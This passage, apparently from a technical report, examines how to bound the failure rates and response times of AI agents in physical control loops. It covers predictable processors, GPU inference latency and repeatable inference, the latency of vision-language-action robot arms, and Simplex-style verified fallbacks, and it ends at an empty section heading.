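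If Waymo updated its software once a month and counted only the miles since the last update, it would have about 17 million miles, or 670,000 hours. The bound for an unseen failure would rise from 2.8 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.5 × 10⁻⁶ per hour. The higher bound is too pessimistic if the update changed little, but counting all the old miles in full is too optimistic.

The record of earlier updates offers a way between the two. If 98 updates in a row introduced no serious fault, the formula (n + 1)/(n + 2) gives a 99 percent chance that the next one won't either. Suppose that in the remaining 1 percent of cases, the new fault causes a failure once in 10,000 hours. The update then adds an expected

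0.01 × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁶ failures per hour,

more than three times the bound from the whole record. Waymo's fleet drives about 22,000 hours a day, so a fault this common would appear about twice a day, and engineers could withdraw the update quickly if they recognised it. A fault that occurs once in 10 million hours would probably stay hidden for more than a year, by which time Waymo would have changed the software again.

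Evidence gathered before a software change counts for more when engineers can show that the change affects only one part of the system. This is difficult for a neural network, because retraining it for one purpose can alter its behaviour in unrelated situations. New operating conditions also weaken old evidence, even if the software stays the same. Littlewood and Strigini found no way to use a program's reliability in one environment to predict its reliability in another, and Waymo's good record on city streets did not carry over to freeway closures.

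Few AI agents in control loops will have a record as long as Waymo's. An agent that runs continuously in 100 plants accumulates 876,000 hours in a year, so a failure that has not occurred in that time could still occur at a rate as high as 3.4 × 10⁻⁶ per hour. The bound doubles if the developer replaces the underlying language model halfway through the year and the old hours no longer count.

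## Predictable processors and repeatable model inference

Even Waymo's driving record is too short to measure the rarest failures. Engineers can avoid some of this measurement by making the system itself more predictable. They can build hardware on which an upper bound on execution time is easy to calculate, whereas PROARTIS and PROXIMA used randomised caches. For a language model, they also need software that always gives the same answer to the same prompt.

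### Processors built for the worst case

Edwards and Lee argued in *The Case for the Precision Timed (PRET) Machine* (2007) that processor designers had pursued average speed at the expense of predictable timing. Their main example was aircraft, where authorities certify the software together with its hardware. A manufacturer that plans to build a plane for 50 years has to stockpile enough identical processors to last, because even a slightly improved chip might change the timing and require recertification. They also cited the effort it took to bound the timing of very simple Airbus code on the ColdFire processor.

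A PRET machine would replace caches with scratchpads, which are small, fast memories whose contents the software controls. It would also interleave several threads, which are independent sequences of instructions, in one pipeline. A conventional processor predicts which way a branch will go and loses time when the prediction is wrong. If five threads take turns in a five-stage pipeline, each instruction finishes before the next one from the same thread starts, so the processor doesn't need to predict branches.

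Patmos, an open-source processor for real-time systems, keeps its caches but reorganises them. Its method cache stores whole functions, or large parts of them, and can miss only when the program calls a function, returns from one or reaches a marked point in the code. A wrongly guessed branch therefore cannot push useful instructions out of this cache. On the ColdFire, such evictions caused the timing anomaly.

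| Conventional feature | Predictable replacement | Cost in average speed |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction cache | Method cache | Loads some code that never runs |
| Data cache | Scratchpad | Data that the software cannot place in advance stays in slow memory |
| Guessing at branches | Interleaved threads | One thread alone uses only a fraction of the processor |
| First come, first served access to shared memory | Fixed time slots for each core | Slots go to waste when a core doesn't need them |

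Suppose four cores share a memory, and each in turn gets a slot of 20 cycles, just long enough for one access. A core that misses the start of its slot by one cycle waits 79 cycles and then needs 20 for the access, so the worst case is 99 cycles, whatever the other cores are doing. But even when the other cores are idle, an access takes about 60 cycles on average, three times the 20 cycles it would take on an unshared memory.

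Designers can recover some of the lost speed. FlexPRET, a later PRET processor, reserves pipeline slots for threads with hard deadlines and lets less urgent threads use any that are free.

Schoeberl, Jellum and colleagues (2025), in *Worst-case performance for real-time systems*, warn against treating tight bounds as the goal. The following invented figures, in microseconds, illustrate their argument:

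| Processor | Average time | True WCET | Computed bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complex, built for average speed | 100 | 300 | 900 |
| Built for a low bound | 200 | 250 | 400 |
| Very simple, without caches | 800 | 950 | 1,000 |

Of the three processors, the simplest has the tightest bound on execution time, only 5 percent above the true worst case, but it cannot meet a deadline of 500 microseconds. The complex one always meets the deadline, but nobody can prove that it does. Only the processor designed for a low bound is usable, because it can be proved to meet the deadline. Schoeberl and colleagues therefore propose comparing processors by their average computed bound on a standard set of programs, though this average also depends on the compiler and the analysis tool.

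A compiler can produce single-path code, which executes the same instructions for every input. The code computes both sides of each branch, discards one result, and runs every loop for its maximum number of iterations. On Patmos, such a program can take the same time on every run, so a single measurement gives the WCET. So far, single-path code has performed worse than conventional code with a computed bound.

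### A braking chain bounded at 9,894 cycles

Schoeberl, Khodadad and colleagues (2024), in *Worst-Case Execution Time Analysis of Lingua Franca Applications*, combined Patmos with Lingua Franca and Platin to bound the execution time of a complete application, including its scheduler. Lingua Franca is a language for connecting small pieces of code, called reactions, which run when a timer or a message triggers them. Platin is a static-analysis tool like aiT.

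Besides limiting every loop, programmers have to avoid recursion, function pointers, and the standard functions for printing and allocating memory. Lingua Franca's usual scheduler breaks these rules because it allocates memory and chooses the next reaction as the program runs. The team used an experimental version that works out the order in advance, but only for programs driven by timers.

Their largest example was a model of a driver-assistance system that reads a camera every 17 milliseconds and a laser scanner every 34, and brakes if an object is too close. The braking reaction has to start within 10 milliseconds, or 800,000 cycles on their 80 MHz test board. In the chain they analysed, the scanner and camera each take at most 946 cycles, the two processing steps take 1,786 and 2,130, and scheduling takes 4,086:

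946 + 946 + 1,786 + 2,130 + 4,086 = 9,894 cycles.

This is about 0.12 milliseconds, or 1.2 percent of the time allowed. The large margin is weak evidence about real driver assistance, because the scanner, camera and brake reactions were placeholders and the system did not properly combine the sensor data. But the example shows that engineers can include the scheduler in the bound, where it accounted for 41 percent of the total.

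A language model is far too large for a processor like this one. A model with 7 billion parameters needs about 14 billion arithmetic operations per token. At one operation per cycle, the 80 MHz board would take 175 seconds to produce each token.

### Why a GPU's time per token varies

GPUs are more than 10,000 times faster than that, and the work itself is regular. Many language models perform the same operations for each token regardless of what the text says, much like single-path code. Davies, Crago and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient LLM Inference*, estimate the time per token as

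T = max(T_compute, T_memory) + T_exposed.

T_memory is the time needed to read the model's weights and the stored data about earlier tokens. T_exposed is the time spent on delays that the system cannot overlap with other work, such as waiting for other chips.

When a model serves a single user, reading memory usually takes longer than calculating. Qwen-2.5-7B has 15.2 gigabytes of weights, and NVIDIA's H100 GPU can read 3,350 gigabytes per second, so generating a token should take about 4.6 milliseconds. However, Josef Chen (2026) measured 14.8 milliseconds per token in *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited*.

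Much of the difference comes from kernel launches. A kernel is a small program that runs on the GPU, and this model needs roughly 283 of them per token. An ordinary processor launches them one at a time, and a fast GPU often finishes a kernel before the next one is ready. CUDA Graphs, a feature of NVIDIA's software, record the whole sequence once and replay it with a single command. Chen compared both methods on the H100, taking the median of 30 tokens in each session:

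| | Separate launches | Recorded graph |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of ten sessions | 14.83 ms | 11.78 ms |
| Slowest of the ten sessions | 15.15 ms | 11.85 ms |
| Standard deviation between sessions, as a share of the mean | 0.9% | 0.2% |
| Slowest of three earlier sessions | 27.28 ms | 12.00 ms |

On the L4, a cheaper GPU with much slower memory, the graph saved only about 3 percent because reading the weights took most of the time.

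Chen treats the session at 27.28 milliseconds as an accident of a small sample and relies on the ten later ones. That is reasonable for estimating typical speed, but the slow session is the most informative result for a worst-case bound. Adding the customary 20 percent to the slowest of the ten later sessions would have given a limit of 18.2 milliseconds, which the earlier session exceeded by half. With a recorded graph, the same rule gives a limit of 14.2 milliseconds, which covers every session in the table. However, these figures are medians, so they don't show whether any single token took much longer.

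Other users' requests also affect how long each step takes. A server usually processes several requests as one batch so that it reads the weights only once for all of them, but long conversations slow down everyone who shares the batch. In Chen's tests with recorded graphs, a step for four requests took 14.75 milliseconds when each request had 2,048 tokens of text, and 54.96 milliseconds when each had 16,384.

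Large models also need several chips, which have to exchange results within every layer. Davies and colleagues assume three exchanges per layer, at 1.5 microseconds each when more than 16 chips take part. For a model with 80 layers, this adds

80 × 3 × 1.5 = 360 microseconds per token.

Mixture-of-experts models are less regular because each layer contains many sub-networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. Suppose a batch has 32 tokens and the experts are spread over eight chips. If the router sends four tokens to each chip, the chips all finish together. If it sends 12 to one chip, the others have to wait while that chip does three times the work. The load on each chip depends on what all the users wrote, so a safe bound would have to assume the most uneven distribution possible.

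### Chips with a schedule for every clock cycle

Groq, an American chip company, designed an inference processor that removes many of these delays. NVIDIA licensed the technology and hired Groq's founder in a $20 billion deal, according to Techzine's *Nvidia’s Groq 3 LPU targets agentic AI inference at GTC 2026* (2026). In August 2026, NVIDIA announced that Groq 3 LPX, a rack of 256 of these chips, was in full production and that Nebius would be the first AI cloud to adopt it. Groq still operates as an inference provider and is among the first to offer the rack.

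The design has much in common with a PRET machine. Each chip has 500 megabytes of fast memory, and the compiler controls what goes into it, so there are no hardware-managed caches. Before the program starts, the compiler also sets the clock cycle for every calculation and every transfer between chips. A chip can send data without checking whether the link is free, because the schedule guarantees that it is. NVIDIA explains that the hardware corrects for small differences between the chips' clocks.

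The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis measured the rack running the 31-billion-parameter model Gemma 4 at a median of 3,431 tokens per second with 100,000 tokens of input and 3,382 with 10,000. Both speeds work out to about 0.3 milliseconds per token, so the length of the input made little difference.

The schedule does not cover the whole system, however. NVIDIA pairs the rack with GPUs, which process the prompt and in some configurations also calculate attention for each new token. The two kinds of hardware do not share a clock, so a separate chip passes data between them, as ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA’s Groq 3 LPU Accelerators for Heterogeneous AI Compute* (2026) describes. Bounding the time per token would require a worst-case time for that link and, where the GPUs calculate attention, for the GPUs too.

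Some configurations also use speculative decoding, in which a small model on the Groq chips drafts several tokens and a large model on the GPUs checks them together. If the draft has five tokens, each check yields one to six tokens, depending on how many the large model accepts. The average speed rises, but a safe bound must be based on one token per check.

NVIDIA reports medians, not worst cases. So far, the chips' main contribution to control loops is a design that could let engineers compute a worst-case bound, at least for work that stays inside the rack.

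### The same prompt, a different answer

Even at temperature zero, the same prompt can produce different answers, because rounding makes a sum depend on the order of its numbers.

In a hypothetical example, a computer keeps three significant digits. A model's score for the token "open" is the sum of 0.4, 100 and −100, and its score for "close" is 0.2.

- Adding from left to right, 0.4 + 100 is 100.4, which rounds to 100. Subtracting 100 leaves 0, so the model answers "close".
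- Adding the last two numbers first gives 0, and adding 0.4 gives 0.4, so the model answers "open".

Real models use more digits and add thousands of numbers, so a difference this large is unusual. But a tiny difference is enough to change which token the model picks when two tokens have almost equal scores.

*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), by Horace He and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, attributes varying results for the same input to changes in batch size. Many engineers had blamed the GPU's parallel threads, which can finish in a different order each time, but the paper rejects this explanation because most kernels give identical results when run twice on identical data. When the batch is large, a kernel may add up a long row of numbers in one go. When the batch is small, it may split the row into parts and combine the subtotals, to keep the whole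 GPU busy. The order of addition, which affects rounding, therefore depends on how many other requests arrive at the same moment. The programmer Simon Willison quotes the paper's observation that servers without GPUs have the same problem.

In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) measured the effect on Llama-3.1-8B. They ran 350 requests one at a time, then again on a busy server, with 512 tokens per answer. The two answers to each request were typically identical for hundreds of tokens. After the first different token, however, most pairs had almost nothing in common, because the model chooses each token based on all the earlier ones.

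### The price of repeatability

He and colleagues solved the problem with batch-invariant kernels, which add numbers in the same order for every batch size. Repeated requests then all gave the same answer, but a job took 42 seconds instead of 26. The serving programs vLLM and SGLang adopted the approach, and LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes SGLang's version. The method also works with sampling if the software generates its random numbers from a fixed seed.

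Gond and colleagues found that SGLang's deterministic mode reduced throughput by 24 to 36 percent. In one test, a single request that needed repeatability forced ten others onto the slower kernels, and the server's output fell from 931 to 415 tokens per second. On a server receiving 12 requests per second, the slowest 1 percent of answers took at least 28 seconds with repeatable output, compared with 13 seconds without it.

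LLM-42, their alternative, applies the cost only to the requests that need it:

1. The server generates a group of tokens with the normal fast kernels.
2. It recalculates the group in one pass of fixed size, so the order of addition is always the same.
3. It keeps the tokens up to the first disagreement, adds the correct next token from the recalculation, and discards the rest.
4. It continues from there.

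In the test with 11 requests, LLM-42 produced 911 tokens per second. More than half of all requests discarded no tokens, and in the worst workload the server recalculated 11 percent of its tokens.

But LLM-42 loosens the time bound. With groups of 64 tokens, each round yields between 1 and 64 final tokens, so a 240-token answer needs four rounds if every check succeeds and 240 if every check fails at the first token. Gond and colleagues never observed the 240-round case, but the design doesn't rule it out, and the number of failed checks can depend on what other users are doing.

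Two methods from November 2026 add much less overhead than the original kernels. *BlockLock* (2026) keeps the shape of the batch fixed, so the standard kernels always add numbers in the same order. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) observe that many fast kernels already give the same result for every batch size, and that differences arise when the software switches between kernels or changes their settings. Their method fixes the few values that determine which kernel and settings are used.

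| Method | Reported cost |
|---|---|
| Original batch-invariant kernels | 62% more time in one test |
| SGLang's deterministic mode | 24–36% lower throughput |
| LLM-42, one request in 11 | 2% lower throughput |
| *BlockLock* | 5.4–6.9% more time |
| *Detent* | 4–17% more time per token |

The tests used different models and hardware, so the rows are only roughly comparable. Still, overhead is no longer a strong argument against repeatable inference.

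### Deterministic is not the same as predictable

Repeatable answers are valuable in a safety-critical system. After an accident, investigators can replay the recorded input and obtain the command the agent gave, provided the operator has kept the model, the software and the random seed. After an update, engineers can rerun old cases and know that any change in the answers comes from the update. Many critical systems also run the same calculation on two computers and treat different results as a sign of a hardware fault, which works only if two working computers always produce the same result.

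If inference is repeatable, sending the same request again with the same seed reproduces a wrong answer, so a retry needs a different seed or prompt.

Repeatable inference also doesn't show how a model will behave on inputs that nobody has tested. A conventional controller might set a valve to twice the temperature reading. If engineers test it at 71.3 and 71.4 degrees, they know that the valve setting for any reading in between will be within 0.1 of the setting at the nearer tested reading. In such a controller, a small change in the input can cause only a small change in the output, so a finite number of tests covers a continuous range.

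A language model offers no such assurance. It may output "open" at 71.3 degrees and "close" at 71.4, and do so every time. In Gond and colleagues' experiment, rounding errors alone changed the rest of an answer. Batch-invariant kernels remove those errors for a repeated input, but a new sensor reading or a reworded instruction changes the model's calculations far more than rounding does. In Angell and colleagues' tests, paraphrasing a request could change the probability of a harmful answer by orders of magnitude. The ACAS Xu networks involved no sampling, yet they steered some aircraft into collisions.

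Predictable hardware can therefore provide the worst time per token, one term in the formula for an agent's response time. With a five-second deadline, the large model in the earlier example could generate only 240 tokens. At the median speed of Groq 3 LPX, it could generate about 16,000, enough for nearly all of Nemotron Nano's answers to the maths problems. But the hardware does not determine how many tokens the model generates or which command they contain, so the loop still needs an output cap and a separate check on the command.

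## Robot arms driven by vision-language-action models

Researchers already use vision-language-action (VLA) models to control real robot arms, sending the model's output to the arm as movement commands. Most VLA models generate a fixed amount of output in each call by design, so they do not need the output cap that a language model writing text does. When the model is slow, the arm can keep moving, but it acts on old camera images. The quantity to bound is therefore the age of the information behind each action.

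### From a camera image to an action chunk

A VLA model turns camera images and an instruction into an internal representation, then turns that representation into commands. Early VLA models such as RT-2 and OpenVLA produce each command one token at a time. In its standard setting, OpenVLA uses seven tokens per command: three for movement, three for rotation and one for the gripper. Jung, Moon and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond LLM Serving*, measured 210 milliseconds per command on an RTX 4090, a powerful consumer GPU. The six tokens after the first took 141 of those milliseconds. At this speed the arm gets fewer than five commands per second, while tasks that involve a lot of contact typically need 30.

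Newer models produce an action chunk, a fixed-length sequence of future actions, in one call. Some compute the whole chunk in a single pass. Others start with random numbers and refine the whole chunk in a fixed number of steps, usually between four and ten. In a common version called flow matching, each of the n steps changes the chunk A as follows:

A ← A + v(A, o, τ)/n.

Here o is the observation, τ is the progress from 0 to 1, and v is the network's learned direction from random numbers towards plausible actions.

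The time per call is then roughly a fixed cost for processing the observation plus n times the cost of a refinement step. Nguyen, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *vla.cpp*, describe software that runs eleven VLA models on different kinds of processor. For one of them, NVIDIA's GR00T N1.7, they found a time of about

32.6 + 5.8n milliseconds

on a mid-range GPU. For 16 steps the formula gives 125.4 milliseconds, and the measured time was 126.4. In simulated tasks the model succeeded in 95 to 99 of 100 attempts whether it used one step or 16, so engineers may be able to meet a tighter deadline by using fewer steps.

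The number of operations is as easy to bound as in a conventional program. This also holds for OpenVLA, which is slower but always generates seven tokens. A VLA model that wrote out its reasoning before acting would need a limit on its output length. Instructions also need a maximum length, because longer ones take more time to process. But a fixed number of operations does not by itself bound the running time, because the time per operation on a GPU varies.

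### How long a chunk has to last

Nguyen, Truong and Le (2026), in *vla.simd*, work out when a model can supply actions without interruption. If the controller uses f actions per second and the model takes T seconds, the delay in control steps is

d = f × T, rounded up.

If a robot executes 20 actions per second and the latency is 150 milliseconds, it needs d = 20 × 0.15 = 3 actions before the new chunk arrives. At 160 milliseconds, d = 3.2, so it needs a fourth. Some papers round down to 3, which leaves out the fourth action.

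The simplest robots stop while the model computes their next actions. In *Same Path, Less Time*, Fuyi Chen (2026) gives the example of a robot that executes eight actions and then stands still for three steps, so it averages 14.5 actions per second instead of 20.

To keep the robot moving, the software must request the next chunk before the current one runs out. Suppose a chunk has ten actions, planned for steps 0 to 9 after the camera image. It arrives at step 3, when the first three actions are already out of date, so the software discards them. If the software requests a chunk every s steps, one call at a time, and a chunk has H actions, the supply never runs out as long as

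d ≤ s and s + d ≤ H.

In the example, s can be anything from 3 to 7. With s = 3, the robot uses actions 3, 4 and 5 of each chunk, which are based on images 150, 200 and 250 milliseconds old.

Suppose one call takes 350 milliseconds. The software requested the chunk at step 3, so it arrives at step 10, just as the old chunk runs out. The robot never pauses, and a monitor that only checks whether an action is available would raise no alarm. But the last action before the new chunk arrives is based on an image 450 milliseconds old.

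In this scheme an action's position in the chunk determines its age, so no action can be older than H − 1 steps, or 450 milliseconds here, however slow the model is. If the valid actions run out before the next chunk arrives, the robot needs a fallback, which in Fuyi Chen's software is to hold the arm's position. Other software starts every chunk from its first action, whenever the chunk arrives. The latency then adds to the age of every action, so a very slow call can make the actions arbitrarily old.

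Delays outside the model also slow the arm's response. *Toward Real-Time VLAs* (2026) reports an average of about 51 milliseconds between the camera taking an image and the program receiving it, and another 15 between a command and the arm's movement. Together, these delays exceed the 62 milliseconds the model took. With them included, the oldest action in the example would take effect about 516 milliseconds after the camera took the image.

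### A UR10e arm on four computers

Nguyen, Ho and colleagues tested a UR10e, an industrial robot arm, with SmolVLA, a small model that they trained further on 80 demonstrations of the task. The arm had to pick up a cup, carry it to a basket and release it. It executed 25 actions at 20 per second and then waited for the next chunk. If L is the time from request to answer, the effective rate is about

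25 / (L + 25/20) actions per second.

The model ran on four computers, with 20 attempts on each. The last column gives the longest time the arm could take to respond to a change in the scene, calculated with a formula from *FASTER* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2026). In the worst case, something changes just after the camera takes an image. The arm then waits for the model's answer to that image, executes 25 outdated actions, and waits for another answer. The whole sequence takes 2L + 1.25 seconds, where L is the wait for one answer.

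| Computer | Time per request | Actions per second | Successes out of 20 | Slowest response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop with RTX 5070 GPU | 111 ms | 17.7 | 15 | 1.5 s |
| Mac Mini M4 | 582 ms | 12.8 | 12 | 2.4 s |
| Intel i9 processor, no GPU | 2,164 ms | 7.1 | 12 | 5.6 s |
| Ryzen 7 processor, no GPU | 3,653 ms | 5.0 | 14 | 8.6 s |

The latency ranged from 111 to 3,653 milliseconds because the computers differed, so the figures do not show how much it varies on any one computer. The slowest computer took 33 times as long as the fastest but had only one fewer success. All 27 failures occurred when the arm released the cup.

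The cup and the basket did not move, so an image almost five seconds old was still accurate. For the same reason, a two-armed robot succeeded in at least nine of ten attempts even when the researchers added delays of up to two seconds. These results therefore don't show that delay is harmless. Nguyen, Ho and colleagues acknowledge that their scenes were nearly static and that moving objects need further tests. If someone had moved the basket at the wrong moment, the arm on the slowest computer could have continued towards the old position for several seconds.

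### Real-time chunking

If the arm keeps moving during inference, the new action chunk may not match the old one when it takes over. *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies* (Black, Galliker and Levine, 2025) describes an arm approaching an obstacle, with the old chunk leading over it and the new one leading under it. If the arm switches abruptly, it has to accelerate violently. Averaging the two chunks can steer it into the obstacle.

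Their method, real-time chunking, makes the new chunk continue the old one:

1. The software forecasts the delay d as the longest of the most recent delays.
2. It ties the first d actions of the new chunk to those of the old chunk, because the arm will execute them before the new chunk is ready.
3. It pulls the following actions towards the old plan, with a strength that fades further into the future.
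4. It leaves the actions beyond the end of the old chunk free.

The model fills in the rest of the chunk much as image software fills in a missing part of a picture. The method works on any model that refines its chunks step by step, without retraining.

Black and colleagues tested real-time chunking on a two-armed robot with six tasks, including lighting a candle with a match. The VLA model π0.5 controlled the robot at 50 actions per second, and they also ran tests with added delays of 100 and 200 milliseconds. With real-time chunking, the added delays did not reduce how quickly the robot completed its tasks. When the robot instead stopped for each call to the model, it became steadily slower as the delay grew. Averaging overlapping action chunks made the arms shake enough to trigger the robot's protective stop at both added delays.

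The method makes each call slower, however. A call took 97 milliseconds instead of 76, and in Fuyi Chen's implementation it took about 1.8 times as long as an ordinary call. The forecast is also based only on recent delays. If a call takes longer than any of them, the arm will have executed actions that the new chunk was partly free to change, and the arm may still jump.

However smoothly the arm moves, new camera images cannot change its course while it executes the d fixed actions. *Understanding Asynchronous Inference Methods for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) therefore separates the jump between chunks from the problems of old observations and of actions that cannot adapt once the robot has committed to them. One method in the comparison, VLASH, gives the model an estimate of where the arm will be when the chunk arrives, but not of where a moving object will be. Another adds a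 small network that corrects every action using the latest observation. This gives the arm newer information to act on, but the correction comes from another learned model.

### Which tasks suffer from delay

In *VLALAGBENCH*, Wen, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured how delay affects a robot arm's success with moving objects. They simulated a basket, plate or cabinet moving along a closed path at up to 0.2 metres per second, and varied the latency from 0 to 250 milliseconds. The arm executes 20 actions per second, normally taking five from each chunk. Each success rate comes from 200 attempts.

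| Task | What it requires | Main cause of failures with π0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Drop a package into a moving basket | Keeping up with the basket; its opening is 12.2 cm wide | Pauses |
| Set a bowl on a moving plate | Placing it within 3 cm of the centre | Pauses and old observations |
| Pick up a bowl from a moving cabinet | Closing the gripper at the right place | Old observations |
| Open a drawer in a moving cabinet | Staying in contact while pulling | Pauses |

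When objects were nearly motionless, 200 milliseconds of latency changed π0.5's success rate by only a few percentage points. When they moved at 0.1 metres per second, 100 milliseconds reduced success with the plate from 71.5 to 40.5 percent, while success in picking up the bowl fell only from 86.5 to 74.0 percent. The arm stopped during each model call in these tests.

Old observations matter because a plate moving at 0.1 metres per second travels 2 centimetres in 200 milliseconds, two-thirds of the permitted error. Pauses matter because the model learned from demonstrations with stationary objects and moves at nearly the same pace however fast the target is. With 200 milliseconds of latency, the pauses reduced the arm's average approach speed towards the basket by 34 percent, and the arm failed to catch up with it.

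Requesting chunks during movement removes the pauses, which restored most of π0.5's lost success on the basket and drawer tasks. It reduces the age of observations only if the software also requests chunks more often. At 50 milliseconds of latency, stop-and-wait execution uses observations that are 150 milliseconds old on average. If the software starts each call as soon as the last one ends, the average falls to 50 milliseconds. On the plate task, this schedule outperformed even stop-and-wait execution with no latency. At 200 milliseconds of latency, the average falls only from 300 to 275 milliseconds.

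Wen and colleagues found that delay has much the same effect as a faster target. They multiply the target's speed by

λ = 1 + a × (relative increase in average age) + b × (idle steps per executed action)

and look up the success rate at that higher speed. For π0.5 and the plate, a is 0.33 and b is 0.32. With stop-and-wait execution and 200 milliseconds of latency, the average age rises from 100 to 300 milliseconds and the arm idles for four steps per five actions. This gives

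λ = 1 + 0.33 × 2 + 0.32 × 0.8 ≈ 1.9,

so a plate moving at 0.1 metres per second is about as difficult as one moving at 0.19 without delay. For latencies that they had not used to fit the formula, its predictions for π0.5 had a typical error of 5.7 percentage points. But a formula for the average success rate does not bound what happens in any one attempt.

A separate simulation in *RAVEL* (2026) isolates the effect of image age by freezing the scene while the model runs. When the images were eight control steps old instead of two, the success rate with moving objects fell from 46.9 to 31.1 percent. On a real arm, Wen and colleagues made only five attempts per setting. With a bowl moving at 0.05 metres per second and 267 milliseconds of latency, the arm succeeded twice when it stopped for each call to the model and all five times when it sent requests continuously.

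### Putting a limit on age

To turn age into a safety margin, engineers also need to know how fast things can move. A worker walking at 1.5 metres per second covers about 0.77 metres in the 516 milliseconds from the earlier example. If the arm must stay half a metre from the worker, a plan that keeps exactly that distance in the camera image could lead to a collision.

Ordinary software can limit the age of the robot's actions, whatever the model's worst-case execution time. It records when the camera took each image and rejects any action based on an image that is too old. Engineers can analyse this software by conventional methods, but they still need to establish that the robot can do something safe when an action is rejected. A safety filter can also check each command against newer sensor readings.

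*Semantically Adaptive Control Barrier Functions with Vision-Language Models for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) describes a mobile robot whose controller discards a vision-language model's interpretation of the scene after 1.8 seconds and relies on a geometric limit instead. The software counts the 1.8 seconds from the moment the interpretation arrives. If the model took two seconds to produce it, the controller could be relying on an image 3.8 seconds old. To guarantee a maximum age, the software would have to count from the moment the camera took the image.

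Lu and colleagues calculate how quickly an arm that keeps moving can respond to a sudden event. The response takes at least the latency and at most the latency plus the interval between calls to the model. For π0.5 on an RTX 4060, a cheaper GPU, this gives 303 to 637 milliseconds. Their method, FASTER, refines the first action in a single step and sends it to the robot while the model is still refining later ones, which lowers the range to 239 to 505 milliseconds. They demonstrated it on an arm that plays table tennis. The calculation assumes that every call takes the same time, so the upper figures are not guaranteed worst-case bounds.

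### Median latencies and success rates

Most published latencies are typical values. *TurboVLA* (2026), for example, reports the median of 50 calls after a warm-up, excluding the time to prepare and transfer the images. Nguyen, Truong and Le also use medians, but warn that uninterrupted movement depends on the longest total delays from observation to action. On their UR10e arm, sending data to and from the computer added between half a second and a second.

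Wen and colleagues give the 99th-percentile latency for several GPUs, which is more informative but still far from a worst case. A robot making continuous 150-millisecond calls makes 100 calls in 15 seconds, so it would exceed its 99th percentile about four times a minute. Jung and colleagues come closest to a worst-case figure. They take the longest delay in each simulated episode, average these maxima over the episodes, and add 50 percent. Industry has long added a margin to the longest observed time; Jung and colleagues use a larger margin than usual but add it to an average. None of these studies proves a bound or estimates a pWCET.

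The results for safety are weaker still. The Wen paper and both Nguyen papers judge an attempt by whether the robot completed the task, and none reports the number of unwanted collisions or how hard the arm pressed on anything. An arm that hits the basket and then drops the package into it counts as a success. Even the model that completed all 200 simulated attempts in the tests by Nguyen, Ho and colleagues could have a failure rate of up to 1.5 percent, by the rule of three.

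## A verified fallback behind an unverified agent

Nobody has proved a useful bound on the harm that a large learned policy can do, but engineers can build a system whose safety does not depend on the policy. The best-known design is the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha described in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001). It combines a capable but unverified controller, a simple verified fallback, and a rule for switching between them. Crenshaw (2008), a doctoral student of Sha's, describes it as a way to keep the safety of one algorithm while gaining the features of another. Zheng and colleagues put a Simplex layer at the base of their proposed design for physical systems that contain large AI models.

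For example, a fast but unverified program sorts a list, and a verified check tests whether the result is in order and contains the same items. If the result fails this check or the program takes too long, a slow, verified program sorts the original list instead, so the final result is correct whatever the fast program does.

Physical actions are harder to protect because the system may not be able to undo them. If a program fails to sort a list, the original list still exists, but a valve that opened by mistake may already have released gas. The safety gate therefore has to check each action before it happens and confirm that the fallback could still recover afterwards.

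### The last moment to brake

Let h again be a function that is zero or more wherever the system is safe, and let V(x) be the lowest value h would reach if the fallback took over in state x. The safe set contains the states for which V(x) is at least zero. It excludes states that are safe now but from which the system would later become unsafe under the fallback.

Take a vehicle that drives at 20 metres per second and can brake at 5 metres per second squared. Its fallback is to brake until it stops, which takes

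v² / (2a) = 20² / (2 × 5) = 40 metres.

If the vehicle is 30 metres from a wall, it has not hit anything, but it has left the safe set and braking can no longer prevent a collision.

Now suppose the gate checks the vehicle's state every 0.2 seconds. Any action it permits continues until the next check, so the vehicle needs enough room for that action and for braking afterwards:

| Action for the next 0.2 seconds | Distance covered | Braking distance afterwards | Distance needed now |
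|---|---|---|---|
| Brake at 5 m/s² | 3.9 m | 36.1 m | 40.0 m |
| Keep the same speed | 4.0 m | 40.0 m | 44.0 m |
| Accelerate at 3 m/s² | 4.1 m | 42.4 m | 46.5 m |

At 45 metres from the wall, the gate lets the agent keep its speed but not accelerate. At 43 metres, it rejects both actions and brakes.

Waiting three seconds for a language model's answer before braking would add 60 metres, for a total of 104. The gate must therefore work without waiting for the model.

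The distance at which the sensors can reliably detect an obstacle then limits the vehicle's speed. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) uses a laser-based detector guaranteed to find any obstacle at distance x whose height is at least kx + b, where k and b depend on the sensor and the algorithm. If k were 0.01 and b were 0.1 metres, the detector would find any obstacle at least 0.7 metres tall from 60 metres away. The vehicle in the example could then drive at up to 23.5 metres per second with a 0.2-second gate, but only 13.3 metres per second if it also had to wait three seconds for a model.

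Only the gate and the fallback have hard deadlines in this design. Both can be short programs with a limit on every loop, so engineers can bound their worst-case execution time as Airbus does for flight software. The agent needs only a timeout, after which the gate treats a missing proposal like a rejected one. The agent must not be able to slow the gate down, for example by competing with it for memory. The simplest way to prevent this is to run them on separate hardware.

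### Ground-collision avoidance on the F-16

The US Air Force has used this approach on the F-16 since 2014, with a human pilot as the unverified controller. The aircraft's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System repeatedly predicts the path the F-16 would follow if it immediately rolled its wings level and pulled up, and compares that path with a digital terrain map. If the path comes too close to the ground, the system takes over, carries out the manoeuvre and then returns control to the pilot.

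The system intervenes as late as it safely can, because fighter pilots often fly low on purpose and would probably switch off a system that kept interrupting them.

The Air Force credits the system with saving at least ten pilots. One of them, a student flying over Arizona in 2016, lost consciousness in a hard turn, and the system pulled the aircraft out of a steep dive. These cases show that a late automatic takeover can work in service, but calculating a failure rate would also require the number of times the system should have intervened and did not. The task also suits this design unusually well, because the ground is fixed and mapped, and an aircraft in flight can usually pull up.

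### Fifty attempts at a gate with a 5 percent error rate

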